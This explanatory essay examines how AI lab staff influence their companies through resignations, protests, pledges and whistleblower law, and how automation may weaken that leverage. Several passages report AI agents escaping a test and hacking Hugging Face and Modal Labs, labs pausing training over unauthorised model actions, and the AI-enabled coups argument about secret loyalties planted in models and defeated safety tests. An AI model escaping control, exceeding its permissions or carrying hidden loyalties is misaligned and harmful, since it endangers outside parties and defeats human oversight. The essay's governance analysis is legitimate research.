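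The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, credits the colleagues who confirmed the story. Both explanations are plausible, and knowing how many people had seen the post before Hubinger replied would help distinguish between them. Coxon had also prepared the announcement, and The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive article quoting him 18 minutes before he posted. Giving a newspaper advance notice is a normal way to publicise a warning and does not affect whether the warning is true, though sceptics took it as a sign of a coordinated campaign.

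Anthropic first said it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, while OpenAI declined to comment to several news outlets. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Amodei agreed with Coxon more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon thought private companies should not decide whether to build self-improving AI, and that a temporary ban might be necessary. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and his plan let Anthropic choose its own speed while outside evaluators watched. According to paddo, this agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was fair on 13 September, but Anthropic did more later in the autumn.

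### David Robinson and Shaya Zarkesh

David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years there. He had led the safety team's work on transparency and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. He also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson argued that OpenAI worked by trial and error, releasing systems and improving safeguards when something went wrong. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. One of his examples was a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out on another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing.

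Robinson wanted labs to learn from nuclear power stations, where layers of backup and slow planning stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. Robinson's main complaint was the pace of its launches, which OpenAI did not promise to slow.

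J. Nathan Matias (2026), a researcher who knows Robinson and calls him principled and pragmatic, treated the resignation itself as evidence. Matias wrote that others should notice if someone like that decides a problem is "too endemic to solve from the inside". This reasoning is sensible for people who know Robinson, but strangers have to rely on Matias's opinion of a friend or on Robinson's arguments.

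爱范儿 describes online commenters who wanted everyone leaving an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much equity they held and how much they had sold. Robinson's holdings are not public, but after three and a half years he had probably vested most of his first grant.

The commenters' demand is reasonable, but it puts leavers in a difficult position. People who stay longer know more, so their criticism is better informed, but they have also vested more equity, so they give up less by resigning. By the time researchers know enough to convince outsiders, they will usually have stayed long enough to look rich. Critics could say that Robinson had already made his money and that Coxon had only recently joined.

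Shaya Zarkesh's case falls between these two. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers and later led a research infrastructure team. He left in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. He first explained his reasons publicly in late November, a week after Anthropic went public. If he still owned vested shares, the share price of the company he was criticising affected his own wealth.

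In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes less about particular risks than about how well-meaning people come to accept them. Zarkesh argues that because Anthropic's staff believe their company is more responsible than its rivals, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to compromise on safety when caution would mean falling behind. In Zarkesh's view, they also have a reason to think badly of their rivals, because if OpenAI were trustworthy, Anthropic would have less excuse for speeding up.

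As evidence, Zarkesh describes how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and later still it saw progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. These changes fit his explanation, but also a simpler one, that a growing company with large investors wanted to win.

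Sharma's letter to his colleagues was mainly a goodbye, but Zarkesh wrote to change his colleagues' minds. He said he had not recognised his own "motivated reasoning" until he left and had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), he urged his former colleagues to talk to people elsewhere in the industry, and wanted Amodei and Sam Altman to talk to each other more. If enough of his former colleagues listen, his letter could partly make up for the loss of a critic.

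### Did any decision change?

A resignation can come shortly before a decision without causing it. It is more likely to have been a cause if the company's leaders had refused something before the resignation, granted it afterwards and had no other new reason to do so.

| Who left | What happened soon afterwards | Did the resignation cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and Leike | OpenAI dissolved their team | Probably, but it was the opposite of what Leike wanted |
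| Sharma | No visible change | |
| Hitzig | No visible change | |
| Coxon | Amodei published his essay, and Anthropic later took steps to slow down | Perhaps in part |
| Robinson | OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model | Very unlikely |
| Zarkesh | Amodei announced measures to slow the next generation of models | Very unlikely |

Constantin reports that the model had failed OpenAI's own safety tests, which is enough to explain why the company shelved the launch, even though Robinson's essay appeared the same week. If those tests followed the framework whose drafting Robinson had led, his work at OpenAI did more to stop the launch than his departure did.

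Amodei's announcement came within days of Zarkesh's letter, too little time for a company to rearrange its research plans. An updated version of the letter already credits Anthropic with delaying its next large pretraining run, moving a substantial number of capability researchers to safety and embedding outside evaluators in the company. Zarkesh calls these "meaningful unilateral sacrifices".

They are also the best candidates for something Coxon changed. In September Amodei had ruled out a halt to training, and by December Anthropic was delaying a training run. The delay is far from an industry-wide ban, but it is closer to what Coxon wanted than the essay was.

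The effect of Coxon's resignation is hard to isolate because Anthropic was under other pressures in the same direction, most of which had started earlier. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow AI development. Both companies had paused some training to investigate unauthorised actions by their models. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that he favoured a slower pace and binding rules. Amodei may well have been drafting his essay already, since four days is a short time to write a major statement of company policy.

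Coxon most plausibly affected the timing and the politics. His posts made it awkward for Amodei to stay silent, and they gave politicians a story to react to. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. Senator Bernie Sanders also responded, but he was already working on a bill to pause AI development. Minutes or messages from Anthropic's leadership in August would show whether they had decided on the delay before Coxon left. Without those records, it is reasonable to give him only a small share of the credit.

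The clearest effect of these resignations was that OpenAI closed its superalignment team. The resignations may also have had effects that outsiders can't see. For example, a manager who remembers Leike's resignation may give the next safety team its chips without an argument. But OpenAI closed several more safety teams over the next two years, which would have been less likely if it had learned that lesson.

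### Should worried staff stay?

Many people who worry about AI think that researchers who share their worry should stay at the labs. A company that loses its most cautious employees keeps building models and hires replacements. The replacements are likely to be less cautious, because people who share the leavers' concerns now have a reason not to apply. This leaves less worried people in charge of the same technology.

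Gwern thinks OpenAI has already replaced safety-minded staff who left with less cautious people, and describes the replacements as "careerists and spooks". The description is pejorative, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff before and after 2024. But resignations can make a company less cautious in this way, and even one can matter, depending on who leaves. Suppose a committee of nine decides whether to delay a launch, and five of its members usually favour caution. If one of the five resigns and the replacement is less worried, the cautious members lose their majority.

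This argument assumes that the critic has some influence to lose. Leike led a team that OpenAI had publicly promised 20% of its computing power, and he still could not get enough. Someone in that position can spend years losing the same dispute while the company points to their presence as proof that it takes safety seriously.

Staying can also change the employee. People who believe they are the responsible ones may gradually find reasons to approve of whatever their company does, as Zarkesh thinks he did, and those who stay in order to object may stop wanting to. This change is hard for people to notice in themselves, and it weakens the case for staying even for those who are confident of their own judgement.

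Resigning makes a researcher's warning more credible. When current employees warn that their company's product could kill everyone, sceptics can reply that they are advertising how powerful it is. Coxon insisted in his first posts that the warning was "not a marketing stunt", and giving up his equity made this easier to believe. People who leave also no longer answer to managers who decide their pay and projects, but confidentiality agreements can still keep the most useful details from the public, as Sharma's experience shows.

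Whether a critic should stay or leave depends heavily on how much influence they have. Suppose an employee expects a 2% chance each year of preventing a serious mistake by arguing inside the company, or nearly 10% over five years. If resigning publicly has a single 5% chance of preventing it, the employee should stay. But if managers have stopped listening and the yearly chance is only 0.5%, the chance over five years is about 2.5%, and the employee should leave. These chances are very hard to estimate, and employees who like their jobs and have equity left to vest will be tempted to overestimate their influence inside the company.

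The effect of a resignation also depends on the researcher's job. Leike's work was meant to make AI safer, so his departure set back safety at OpenAI, whatever he wrote afterwards. Coxon's work made models more capable. If he was right about the race, his departure slowed it a little, at least until Anthropic replaced him, even if nobody read his posts. The argument for staying is therefore much stronger for safety researchers with real authority than for people who train the largest models, unless those people can use their position to change how the company trains its models.

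Hubinger and Coxon were more effective together than either would have been alone. Coxon's sacrifice drew attention to the claim and gave journalists much more reason to ask about it, and Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, could confirm that it was true. Coxon asked other researchers whether they would keep their heads down or "call for different conditions", which they could do whether they resigned or stayed.

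## Can staff change company decisions while staying in their jobs?

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed Jacob Coxon's warning about Anthropic and went on working there. Most employees who disagree with a lab's leaders also stay, though they usually object less publicly. They argue on the company's internal chat, sign letters or turn down a project. Many never mention quitting, but leaders may still give way because they wonder who might quit.

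In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI investor says that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep top researchers. Staff can have this influence without threatening to leave. In the first section's model, leaders concede once they see more than a 25% chance of a walkout. Suppose their estimate starts at 15%, and then 300 researchers complain about a decision in front of their managers. People that angry are more likely than others to leave, so the leaders raise their estimate to 30% and concede.

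The influence of staff who stay is hard to prove. Leaders who change course rarely admit that they feared losing people, because that would invite more demands. They are more likely to say that the evidence changed their minds, which is sometimes true. Staff, meanwhile, are tempted to take credit for decisions the leaders would have made anyway. Decisions that upset a lab's researchers have often upset politicians, customers and journalists too, which makes the effect of staff pressure hard to isolate.

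### Google and Project Maven

Google's employees won the best-known concession of this kind in 2018. The year before, Google had agreed to help the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. By April 2018, more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked Google to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for warfare. About 4,000 employees, roughly 5% of the workforce, eventually signed, and about a dozen people resigned.

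In June, Diane Greene, who then ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. Google would still do other work for the military.

A dozen resignations could not hurt a company of about 85,000 people, but they showed that some of the signatories were serious. Google also had reason to worry about further departures, because it was competing with every other large technology company for machine-learning specialists. The concession cost Google fairly little. It had told staff that the contract was worth about $9 million, less than a hundredth of 1% of its yearly revenue, although leaked emails suggested that executives hoped the contract would grow to $250 million a year.

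That October Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary certifications. If the missing certifications would have ruled Google out anyway, it did not lose the contract by keeping to its principles.

The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google kept its 2018 promise about weapons for less than seven years. It dropped the promise in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI, and signed its classified Pentagon agreement in April 2026. Google had also become less tolerant of protest, and in April 2024 it fired 28 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Staff had won the 2018 promise by protesting, but by 2025 Google's leaders apparently expected less protest if they broke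 it. Many of the original signatories had probably left by then, and rival labs were also taking military work.

### The donation that Greg Brockman dropped

In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. Leading the Future said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI employees criticised the first gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation.

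In June 2026 Brockman told staff on the company's internal chat that he felt "terrible" that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He had "no plans to donate more at this time". He did not announce this publicly, and the press found out only at the end of September.

In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) used internal messages to present the story as a victory for the staff. On 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post for employees. In the post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the company said the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Brockman sent his message ten days later.

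OpenAI says it had no decision to reverse because the money was never its own. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputes how separate OpenAI was from the super PAC, reporting that Chris Lehane, who leads the company's global affairs work, helped advise on setting it up. If that is right, the staff were objecting to something closer to company policy than to a colleague's private politics.

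The timing makes it unclear how much the staff mattered. In February the super PAC said the second gift would arrive by the end of March, so it was already late when the argument peaked in June. In a May interview, Brockman said he disagreed with some of the group's spending. He may already have been losing interest, or employees may have been complaining since the winter. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, attributes the change to "intense backlash" more generally. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credits pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. A group of OpenAI employees promised the alliance more than $200,000, but only in July, so that money can't have caused the change.

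Staff pressure probably mattered, because Brockman gave his colleagues' distraction as a reason for his decision long before the press knew of it. But he was writing to those colleagues, so he had a reason to emphasise their feelings. A distraction is also a much milder problem than a walkout, and he may have wanted to end it without expecting anyone to leave.

He gave up very little, because he kept $25 million and the phrase "at this time" left him free to donate later. The super PAC did not badly need the money. According to the Center for Political Accountability (2026), it had already raised nearly $76 million, about a hundred times as much as the Guardrails Alliance had by the end of June.

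### State laws and the Pentagon

Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had also helped change OpenAI's position on regulation. The company used to oppose regulation and candidates who supported it, but has begun working with lawmakers in several states. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. A spokesperson agreed that there was "a lot of debate inside OpenAI" but said that "what we're seeing in our own technology" ultimately drove its positions.

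These accounts are compatible. Researchers are usually the first to see what a new model can do, so executives who follow the evidence are partly following what their researchers tell them. Staff can influence a company this way even if nobody fears they will leave.

OpenAI also had strong outside reasons to change. In July it disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Lawmakers behind three state laws called such incidents "a warning shot to us all" in New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). After that, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it needed no auditors. People close to the companies told Curi that executives now see some regulation as inevitable and focus on shaping it. OpenAI's late support for the California bill fits this explanation,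 since a company gives up little by backing a bill that is likely to pass anyway.

A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. This is more persuasive evidence of the researchers' influence than their own claims, because the source plainly disliked that influence. But it is one person's complaint, and a White House official described OpenAI as an incredible partner.

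Comparing companies would help separate the explanations. Every large lab faced the same politicians that autumn, and several had incidents of their own. If labs whose researchers spoke out less came to support the same bills just as quickly, OpenAI's staff probably made little difference.

Curi reports that researchers at Anthropic "complicated" the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic defended its restrictions on military use as its own policy, so its leaders and researchers may have agreed. The talks would have been difficult in any case, because the Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The researchers may also have made the talks harder without changing the result, and it is unclear what Anthropic would have conceded if its staff had been silent.

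Staff objections may even have helped Anthropic's negotiators. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people can bargain better when they have less freedom to make concessions. An executive who says that the best researchers will leave if the company drops its restrictions has a reason for refusing that the other side can't easily rebut. This tactic works only if the other side believes the claim, and it gives executives a reason to exaggerate their researchers' anger.

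### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the hack, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work. These might include ways to check that a rival company or country had slowed down.

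The signatories wanted the option of a pause, since a lab that slows down alone may lose to less careful rivals, but they were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

A first-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later passed 1,300. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Coxon signed six weeks before he resigned.

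Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed the statement by that evening. In November 2023, 97% of OpenAI's staff had signed the letter demanding Sam Altman's return. The comparison understates the strength of support for the newer statement, because senior researchers were much more likely than other employees to sign it.

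Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years and thought its careful wording had won it more signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the wording was too soft. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security breaches to the end of humanity.

The statement is weak evidence of staff power. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that, according to Altman, OpenAI helped shape the wording. Employees take little risk by signing something their chief executive supports, though 267 of the first 1,134 still chose to stay anonymous. The signatories addressed their request to the US government, so a lab could endorse it without changing anything it did. No signatory promised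 to quit, or even to stop work for a day, if the government ignored them.

The statement did show leaders how many of their researchers were worried, and showed those researchers who else was. Both facts would help anyone who later wanted to organise action that required more sacrifice.

### A pledge to stop work if others do

A May 2026 proposal would ask researchers to pledge to stop working on more capable models for a set number of months. The pledge would take effect only once enough researchers at every frontier company had made it. They could then take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal was partly inspired by biologists who agreed not to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules that might evade immune systems.

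Suppose there are three companies and the stoppage lasts three months. It starts once 40% of capability researchers at each company have pledged.

| Company | Capability researchers | Pledges needed | Pledges in June | Pledges in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 400 | 450 | 480 |
| B | 800 | 320 | 330 | 360 |
| C | 500 | 200 | 90 | 210 |

By June, 870 of the 2,300 researchers have pledged, but nobody stops, because company C is 110 pledges short of its threshold. By September C has passed it, and 1,050 people stop together. A loses 48% of its capability researchers, B 45% and C 42%, so no company gains much on the others. If A's 450 had stopped alone in June, A would have lost almost half its researchers while B and C carried on.

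The threshold removes the fear of stopping alone, which is the reason labs give for not slowing down. But it gives a veto to the staff of the least willing company. It also lets each researcher hope that others will make the sacrifice, since one person at A could withdraw in September and the remaining 479 would still meet the threshold.

The pledge would be difficult to verify. The organisers would need to check that each person worked where they claimed, and an email to a work address could reveal the pledge to the employer. They would also have trouble telling whether people had stopped, especially those who stayed in their jobs and said they were doing safety research. A company could encourage its staff to pledge falsely, so that its rivals' researchers would stop while its own continued.

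Managers who learned who had pledged could dismiss those people or move them to other work before the pledges reached the threshold. The organisers would therefore publish only the number of pledges at each company and hide the companies' names. Suppose a researcher values taking part in a successful stoppage at 6, sees a 20% chance that it will happen, and would lose 5 if the employer discovered the pledge and the stoppage never happened. The expected gain is 1.2. With a 50% chance of discovery, the expected loss is 2, so the researcher shouldn't sign. With a 10% chance, the expected loss is 0.4, so signing makes sense. American labour law protects strikes over pay and working conditions, but it may not protect a strike over a product's danger to the public.

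Researchers on H-1B visas who lost their jobs would have the usual 60 days to find a new sponsor, and the stoppage in the example lasts longer than that. The proposal also covers the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose staff might face trouble with the government as well as with their managers.

Finally, the companies could replace some of the missing work, because in the example they would keep more than half of their capability researchers and all of their computers. Companies outside the pledge could also catch up. If the leaders made no progress during the stoppage, a company that started four months behind would still be one month behind after three months, but eight months ahead after a year. A longer stoppage would therefore have to include nearly every company close to the frontier.

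Because of these obstacles, the pledge would probably attract far fewer names than "Pacing the Frontier" did. But leaders could learn more from 100 pledges than from 1,000 signatures, because each pledger would have said what they would do and when. A very low count, though, would help the leaders by showing them that few of their staff were willing to stop. The proposal therefore starts with an anonymous survey of what researchers would agree to and what holds them back.

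### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the day after the press reported Brockman's change of mind, OpenAI said it had dismissed three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the AI-testing nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had signed "Pacing the Frontier". All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the weeks before, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

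OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

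The three described their cases differently. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but would not put that in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had punished all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

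In a joint letter on 8 October, the fired OpenAI employees denied leaking concerns about how well the company could monitor its Astra model. They wrote that abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized", and feared that the company would use their case to limit outside auditors. OpenAI told NPR that it had not abandoned its safety commitment (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

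Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. A company that lets auditors see its most sensitive work needs employees to follow rules about information, and it may be unable to describe a breach without revealing the same information again. OpenAI's chief scientist and its head of safety had both signed "Pacing the Frontier" and kept their jobs, so voicing concern about AI in public is not enough to get someone dismissed. But Korbak and Wang both say their alleged offences involved access OpenAI had given them for their work, which is why the three suspect a pretext. If OpenAI gave its reasons in writing to an independent reviewer, the reviewer could test them without making the information public.

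Even if OpenAI was right, its other employees may become more cautious, because they have to guess at the rule their colleagues broke. Dismissed employees normally lose their unvested equity, as those who resign do, so an employee who presses a complaint can lose as much equity as one who quits. Suppose a safety researcher has $3 million of unvested equity and used to see a 1% chance that pressing a complaint would end in dismissal. If the researcher now puts the chance at 10%, the expected cost of complaining has risen from $30,000 to $300,000.

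This risk is easier to bear for someone several rivals want to hire. The scientists Curi describes as challenging executives are among the best paid in the industry, and their employers would hate to lose them. Less sought-after staff need some other protection.

### Who has a legal right to warn

In June 2024, shortly after OpenAI's threat to take vested equity became public, 13 current and former employees published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six of the 13 stayed anonymous. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks of AI were not yet regulated.

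The signatories asked AI companies to make four promises:

- not to forbid or punish criticism about risks
- to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff criticise the company openly, as long as they protected trade secrets
- not to punish people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed

TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a ‘Right To Warn’ About Looming Trouble* called such rules sensible. It attributed the wave of departures from OpenAI that spring to unease that the company might overlook future dangers, rather than to a secret breakthrough. The last promise is the hardest for a company to make, because employees would decide for themselves when the other channels had failed.

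California has since made part of this law. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting serious dangers, or using contracts to keep them quiet. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must reasonably believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

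These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors and officers. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

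The law leaves out many of the people and complaints in recent disputes. It might not have covered Coxon, because he worked on training models, and it does not protect contractors. It also would not cover an objection to advertising in ChatGPT or to a political donation, because neither is a catastrophic risk. Another California law protects employees more broadly, but mainly when they report something illegal. A DeepMind researcher in London may have more protection, because British law covers workers who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, though it too restricts whom they can tell.

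SB 53 also does not protect employees who go to journalists, post on social media or talk to an outside evaluator such as METR. Even if Korbak told METR only what it needed to know, the law probably did not protect those conversations. If he had reported the same facts to the attorney general, and they showed a serious enough danger, OpenAI could not legally have punished him.

### Why safe voice can replace some resignations

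Researchers sometimes resign because giving up their job makes a warning easier to believe. An attorney general who can demand documents can use them to check the warning, so a researcher who reports to one has less reason to resign. The researcher can then keep the job and the equity, and the company retains someone who knows where its problems are.

Objections may also come earlier than resignations. People tend to put off resigning until they have lost hope, but they can report a problem while it is still easy to fix, when leaders are more likely to give way.

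A safe channel can also do harm if nobody acts on the complaints made through it. An employee may wait months for an answer and tell no one else, when a public letter or a resignation would have warned colleagues at once. SB 53's monthly updates should make this less likely, but the law does not require the company to agree with the complaint.

Legal protection works best when there is also a real chance that staff will leave. It lets a programme manager speak as freely as a famous scientist, but it does not make leaders care as much about losing the manager. If a researcher they badly need supports the manager's complaint, the leaders will have to consider that the researcher might leave.

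## Will the threat to leave still matter when AI does more of the research?

Leaders listen to researchers they can't easily replace. If AI systems can do a researcher's work, the lab loses less when that person leaves, and leaders need fewer people to agree to a plan before going ahead with it. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs and running many of their experiments, though people still chose what to work on.

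### How automation could weaken the threat

In the first section's example, the leaders would lose 40 (*L*) if everyone walked out and 10 (*C*) if they conceded, so they concede if they think the chance of a walkout is above 25%. If AI agents can make up four-fifths of the loss from a walkout, *L* falls to 8. The leaders would then lose less from a walkout than from conceding, so the staff cannot win this concession by threatening to leave, however angry and united they are.

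| Share of the loss that AI makes up | *L* | Chance of a walkout above which leaders concede |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 25% |
| A quarter | 30 | 33% |
| Half | 20 | 50% |
| Seven-tenths | 12 | 83% |
| Four-fifths | 8 | No chance is high enough |

The threat to leave will work for longer when leaders lose little by agreeing to a demand. With *L* at 8, they will still make a concession that loses them 2 if they think the chance of a walkout is above 25%. Staff might therefore still win a better complaints procedure after they have lost the power to delay a model.

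Automation could also make the threat to leave less believable. If every lab needs fewer researchers, rivals will hire fewer and offer them less, so an employee who threatens to leave is more likely to be bluffing.

Researchers may help train their replacements, because the agents they work with record how they solve problems. According to research described by Harvard D3, a Harvard institute that studies digital business, one worker's recorded knowledge can substitute for another's, so each worker who sells it strengthens the firm's position against the rest. The proposed remedy is for workers to bargain jointly over their records. A single researcher who refused to sell would achieve little if colleagues with similar skills agreed to.

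This assumes that AI replaces researchers. If AI only makes them more productive, it strengthens their threat to leave. Suppose agents double what each employee produces but stop working when nobody directs them. In a walkout, the lab would lose the agents' work as well as the employees', so *L* might rise from 40 to 80, and a 13% chance of a walkout would be enough to make the leaders concede.

### How much of the research AI does

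According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a later Anthropic figure that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result.

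On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

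These figures are weak evidence of how many people a lab could do without. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents can replace. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* makes a similar objection to counting code, since nobody knows how to calculate from AI's share of the code how much faster engineers work.

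Estimates of the productivity gain from AI vary a lot. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In August it judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Both estimates could be roughly right, because an engineer who writes code four times as fast may still have to wait for chips. But METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, warned that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to surveys like this.

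How well the agents work without people matters more for staff leverage. OpenAI found that, among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. Very little of its agents' output was high-level planning.

Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude was shown the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. In 64% of cases, it preferred the suggestion from the best model available in April 2026. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time. If the AI judge is reliable, Claude could often suggest a better step when a researcher had made a mistake, but seldom when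 the researcher had chosen well.

AI has gone further in replacing junior staff. The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* reported that Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, said he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks, and added that human internships at OpenAI were likely to be scarce. Interns never had much power over executives, but today's interns are the next decade's senior researchers. If labs stop training them, experienced people may become harder to replace for a while.

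### The AI-enabled coups argument

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that replacing people with AI could remove one of the oldest restraints on leaders, which is that anyone trying to seize a country illegally has always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the government running, and most of them can refuse. In August 1991, for example, a coup in the Soviet Union collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI could do these jobs, the leaders of a coup would no longer have to persuade people to do them.

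Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. The people who build AI could give it secret loyalties that would remain after other institutions adopted it. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone else.

Today, an AI company's chief executive who wanted to hide a secret loyalty in a model would need researchers to prepare the data, run the training and defeat the safety tests. Any of them could refuse, resign or warn somebody. If AI agents could do all this work, the chief executive might need only a few trusted people, or nobody.

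The same reasoning applies to much smaller decisions than a coup, such as cutting a month of safety tests. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that if labs need far fewer researchers, a handful of people could decide whether to develop and release dangerous systems, with few checks inside or outside the company.

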